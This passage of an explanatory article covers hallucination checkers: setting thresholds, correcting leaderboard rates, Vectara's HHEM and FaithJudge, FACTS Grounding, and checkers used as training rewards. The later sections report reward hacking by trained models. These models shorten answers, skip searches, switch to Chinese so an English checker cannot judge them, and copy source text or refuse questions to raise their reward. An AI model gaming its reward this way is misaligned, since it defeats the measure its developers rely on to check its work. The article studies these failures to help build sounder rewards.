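With the editor's costs, the threshold would be 30/31, or 0.97. But checkers' scores rarely work as probabilities on new text, which can have a different share of unsupported sentences from the training data. Roughly half of MiniCheck's synthetic training data is unsupported, for example. Even if a checker's scores were accurate on evenly split data, a score of 0.5 would mean a 95% chance of support in text where only 5% of sentences are unsupported.

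A safer way to choose a threshold is to count the checker's mistakes on a labelled sample of one's own text. The user runs the checker on the sample and counts the missed errors and false alarms at each possible threshold. The user then weights each count by how much harm that kind of mistake does, picks the threshold with the lowest total, and confirms the result on a second sample.

Labelling a random sample is inefficient when errors are rare. A sample of 400 sentences would contain only about 20 unsupported ones, which gives the catch rate a standard error of about 10 points. It helps to set a provisional threshold and sample flagged and passed sentences separately. Suppose the checker flags 2,750 of 10,000 sentences. People label 200 of the flagged sentences and find 27 errors, then label 400 of the passed ones and find 7. Scaled to all 10,000 sentences, this gives about 371 errors caught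 and 127 missed, for a catch rate of 74%. The estimate is still rough because it depends on the 7 errors found among the passed sentences, but the labels also give a good estimate of how many flags are correct.

Sometimes the sample shows that no threshold works. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, used the RAGAS tool to score 20 answers that a person had labelled. All 20 scored below the maximum, including five clean ones, and no threshold separated the clean answers from the faulty ones. Twenty answers are too few to judge RAGAS in general, but they are enough reason for a developer not to rely on it for that task.

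### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose a larger model catches 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. If it rechecks the 275 sentences flagged at the high threshold, it keeps 30 of the real errors and 24 of the false alarms. A person then has 54 sentences to read, and 56% of them are real errors.

If the larger model alone checked all 1,000 sentences, it would flag 135, of which 30% would be real errors. Using both models produces fewer false alarms, and the larger model has to check only about a quarter of the text. But together they miss 20 errors, while the larger model alone misses 10. The calculation also assumes that the two models make independent mistakes, so in practice the second check will usually remove fewer false alarms than calculated here.

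To catch some of the errors that the first checker missed, a user can also send on the passed sentences with the lowest scores. People should also label a small random sample of the confidently passed sentences, because otherwise nobody would notice if the checker started catching a smaller share of errors.

### Correcting a hallucination rate

If a leaderboard used the checker at its high threshold, it would report that the chatbot hallucinates in 27.5% of its sentences, when the true figure is 5%. As with the Yelp descriptions, the observed rate mixes real errors with false alarms, and the same correction applies:

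true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (27.5 − 25) / (75 − 25), or 5%. The uncorrected figures also make models look more alike than they are. A model that hallucinates twice as often, in 10% of its sentences, would have an observed rate of 30%.

The correction works only if the catch rate and false-alarm rate are right for each model on the leaderboard, and checkers often make more false alarms on one model's writing than on another's. Suppose a second chatbot also has a true rate of 5%, but it stays closer to the source's wording, so the checker's false-alarm rate is only 15%. Its observed rate is 18%, and correcting it with the first chatbot's rates gives −14%. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but a smaller error in the assumed false-alarm rate is harder to notice. If the false-alarm rate is 27% and the user assumes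 25%, the corrected rate is 8.8%, which looks plausible but is nearly double the true 5%.

The correction also magnifies random error. With 1,000 sentences, the observed rate of 27.5% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Dividing by the difference between the two rates, 0.5, doubles this to 2.8 points, which is large relative to a true rate of 5%.

### Vectara's HHEM and FaithJudge

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. Each language model summarises the same set of articles, and a fine-tuned checker called HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) scores the summaries. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM judges unsupported. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters, less than a third as many as the smallest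 MiniCheck.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues from Vectara and universities tested how well HHEM agrees with human annotators. On whole summaries from four datasets, its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%, compared with 73.5% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 77.4% for GPT-4o with its best prompt. HHEM scored only 52.6% on FaithBench, though it consists of articles on which HHEM and other detectors had disagreed.

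These results led the researchers to build FaithJudge, a prompted judge. To judge one of FaithBench's ten summaries of an article, it receives the other nine as examples, along with human annotators' marks and explanations of the hallucinated passages. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% for the same model without the examples. These scores exclude borderline summaries, and counting those as hallucinated lowers FaithJudge's score to 77.6%.

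FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones (13%). It therefore flagged 58% of all these summaries, although 66% were hallucinated. With the same error rates, it would flag 17% of summaries from a model that hallucinates in 5% of them. A checker with these error rates overstates hallucination rates below about 42% and understates higher ones.

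FaithJudge also ranked models more accurately than the HHEM leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, the leaderboard put 16 in a different order from the human annotators, while FaithJudge did so for 6. FaithJudge probably had an advantage because it judged the same summaries as the annotators, while the leaderboard draws on a wider set of articles.

Changing the judge affects hallucination rates more than it affects how models rank. Tamber and colleagues used the FaithJudge method to have three models judge the same 511 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash. One judge found 31 hallucinated responses, another 52 and the third 71. All three judges still ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first or second among three models.

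FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article it uses. It can rank new models on a fixed set of articles, but unlike HHEM and MiniCheck, it can't filter answers about new documents.

In late 2025 Vectara launched a harder leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. It still uses HHEM, in its commercial version, with a threshold of 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Vectara's announcement doesn't give the checker's catch rate or false-alarm rate for any of these models. The more capable models may really hallucinate more, but they may also paraphrase and infer more, which could cause extra false alarms.

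The leaderboard reports the share of articles that each model summarises, so a model can't improve its standing unnoticed by refusing the hard ones. The prompt also limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, which stops a model from copying the whole text. But a model can still do well by copying a few sentences, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in measuring hallucination this way.

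### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard uses several large models to judge whether a document supports a response and whether the response does what the user asked. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 1,719 human-written requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A response counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judge every response, and the leaderboard averages their results. Models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average, and using several judges reduces the effect of this self-preference.

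The judges are far from perfect. The table shows each judge's error rates on about 400 human-labelled responses, and the share of OpenAI's o1-preview responses it rejected on the public half of the benchmark. The last column shows the result of the correction formula.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly rejected | o1-preview responses rejected | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
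| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 5% | 31% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 17% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 11% | 35% | 54% |

On average, the judges accepted about 62% of o1-preview's responses, but if these error rates applied to that model, most of its responses would contain something unsupported. The corrected figures are rough because each catch rate comes from only about 60 ungrounded responses. Still, they show that a leaderboard can also overrate a model when the judges miss many errors.

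A response can be fully grounded and still useless. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." FACTS Grounding disqualifies such a response if all three judges agree that it fails to answer the request. These disqualifications lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The rule probably removes only the worst cases. In a separate test, the judges apparently caught 19% to 37% of the inadequate responses, and requiring all three to agree can only lower that share.

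The second version uses two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 320 labelled responses. Both had macro-F1 scores of about 65, compared with 53 to 60 for the three old judges with the original prompt. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash catches 49% of ungrounded responses and wrongly rejects 17% of grounded ones, while GPT-5 catches 68% and wrongly rejects 27%. With those false-alarm rates, a model that never hallucinated would score about 78%. The top score in December 2025 was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the gap between that score and 100% may come from the judges' mistakes.

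The choice of judge can also decide which model wins. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with another model on 30 questions that the supplied text only partly answered. Haiku led by 0.10 when it was the judge, but trailed by 0.02, effectively a tie, when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge.

### Using a checker to train a model

A checker can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The usual reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepts. A common method, GRPO, compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, much as FaithLens's training does. Developers can also use the checker's scores to pair better answers with worse ones, then train the model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

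This reward can favor copying over giving an informative answer. An informative answer with three of its four sentences supported earns 0.75, while a single sentence copied from the source earns 1.0. In 2023, Roit and colleagues had already found that rewarding entailment could make summaries more consistent with the source but less informative.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measured a similar trade-off for factual accuracy. Rewarding only precision, the share of facts that are correct, raised it by 24.7 percentage points, but the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, and some of their facts were less relevant to the question. Another version filled its answers with true but general statements, and its win rate fell to 36.9%. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision 23.1 points higher than the original model's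 and 23% more detail.

At least one large commercial model was trained with a dedicated checker. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a judge, inspired by FACTS Grounding, to find sentences that make a factual claim without evidence in the context. Moonshot used this judge as a reward model for Kimi K2. The report gives no figures for the judge's accuracy or its effect on hallucinations, and doesn't mention whether Kimi K2 learned to exploit the judge.

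Other developers have applied checkers to a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average support for the reasoning sentences to a reward for the right final answer, so well-supported reasoning alone can't get the full reward. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses HHEM to score reasoning sentences and a second model to measure how similar each sentence is to the text before it. The second model helps detect reward hacking, where the model being trained raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

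### A series of exploits in medicine

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) describe how one exploit led to the next. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical texts and answer questions. Its reward combined answer quality with a checker's verdicts, which raised the reward for supported claims and lowered it for contradicted ones.

With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130, since an answer with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the evidence. Ji and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers, and the average rose to 216 characters. The model then answered from memory instead of searching in 98% of cases. A small bonus for searching fixed that, but the average fell to 141 characters. When the researchers also limited the number of searches and checks, the model began to answer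 in Chinese, which the English-language checker couldn't evaluate properly. An instruction to answer in English stopped this.

Training with a weaker checker, a small classifier fine-tuned on medical entailment data, didn't lead to these exploits. The resulting model had 54% of its claims supported, compared with 86% for the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, but its answers were slightly closer to those written by doctors, scoring 0.600 against 0.591 for similarity. Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate reward signal can be better than a strong one.

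The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each model was trained only once, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a gap of 0.009 could be noise. A third checker labelled at least 97% of claims "neutral", so it had almost no effect on the reward, yet the model trained with it scored 0.599. Most of the improvement over the untrained model's 0.538 therefore can't have come from the checkers' verdicts. The researchers attribute it partly to the training set-up, which taught the model to produce answers in the right format.

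The third checker failed partly because the software cut the evidence to 256 tokens, often leaving only one or two sentences of a passage. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of claims labelled "supported" from 0% to 36%. A good benchmark score wouldn't reveal this kind of fault, so developers should look at a checker's verdicts on the model's own answers before training begins.

### Copying, and a reward that discourages it

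Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck as a reward for answering questions from retrieved passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words taken verbatim from the passages. In human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the rest. At these rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences would have about 92% of its sentences supported. Copying 80% would raise this to 96%, even though the sentences it doesn't copy are no more reliable than before.

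The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on this reward. The last column shows how often the answers contained the expected facts.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
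| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Training on pairs of answers | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Every method raised the reward and made the answers shorter and less informative. With a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the model copied as much as before but refused more than twice as often. With a penalty for copying, it refused most questions and wrote more empty sentences, such as "The song was released."

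Part of the problem is that ordinary GRPO rewards or penalises an answer as a whole. If an answer with one copied, one empty and one useful sentence gets a high reward, all three become more likely. Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives each sentence its own reward. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if the passages don't support it, or if the checker accepts it when given only the question as evidence. The last test catches empty sentences. Any other sentence with a checker score p above 0.5 earns

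credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

A score of 0.5 would give a reward of 0, a score of 0.8 would give 0.68 and a score of 0.95 would give 0.93. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the model's eight answers to the same question, so copied, empty and unsupported sentences always rank last.

Pham and colleagues tested the method with four models on five collections of questions. In the median case, it reduced the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. In all 20 cases, the models copied less and refused less often than before training. Without the copying test, Qwen copied more than it had before training, and without the test for empty sentences, its error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

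These results are more convincing than a higher reward would be, because Pham and colleagues measured them with models that were not used in the training. Training pushes a model towards whatever the checker wrongly accepts, so the checker may catch a much smaller share of the errors in the trained model's answers than it did before. Human annotators also found an improvement, judging 24.8% of the trained Llama model's sentences unsupported on 250 questions, down from 33.2%.

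It is less clear whether readers would like the answers better. Two language models compared whole answers from the trained and original models and rated them about equal. People preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original's in 12, and had no preference in the rest. This difference could be due to chance.

The method has its own bias against refusing, because a refusal never earns credit. Qwen's refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2%, and the trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the language model that judged the answers preferred the original model's refusal. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for refusing when the evidence is missing, but they haven't tested it.
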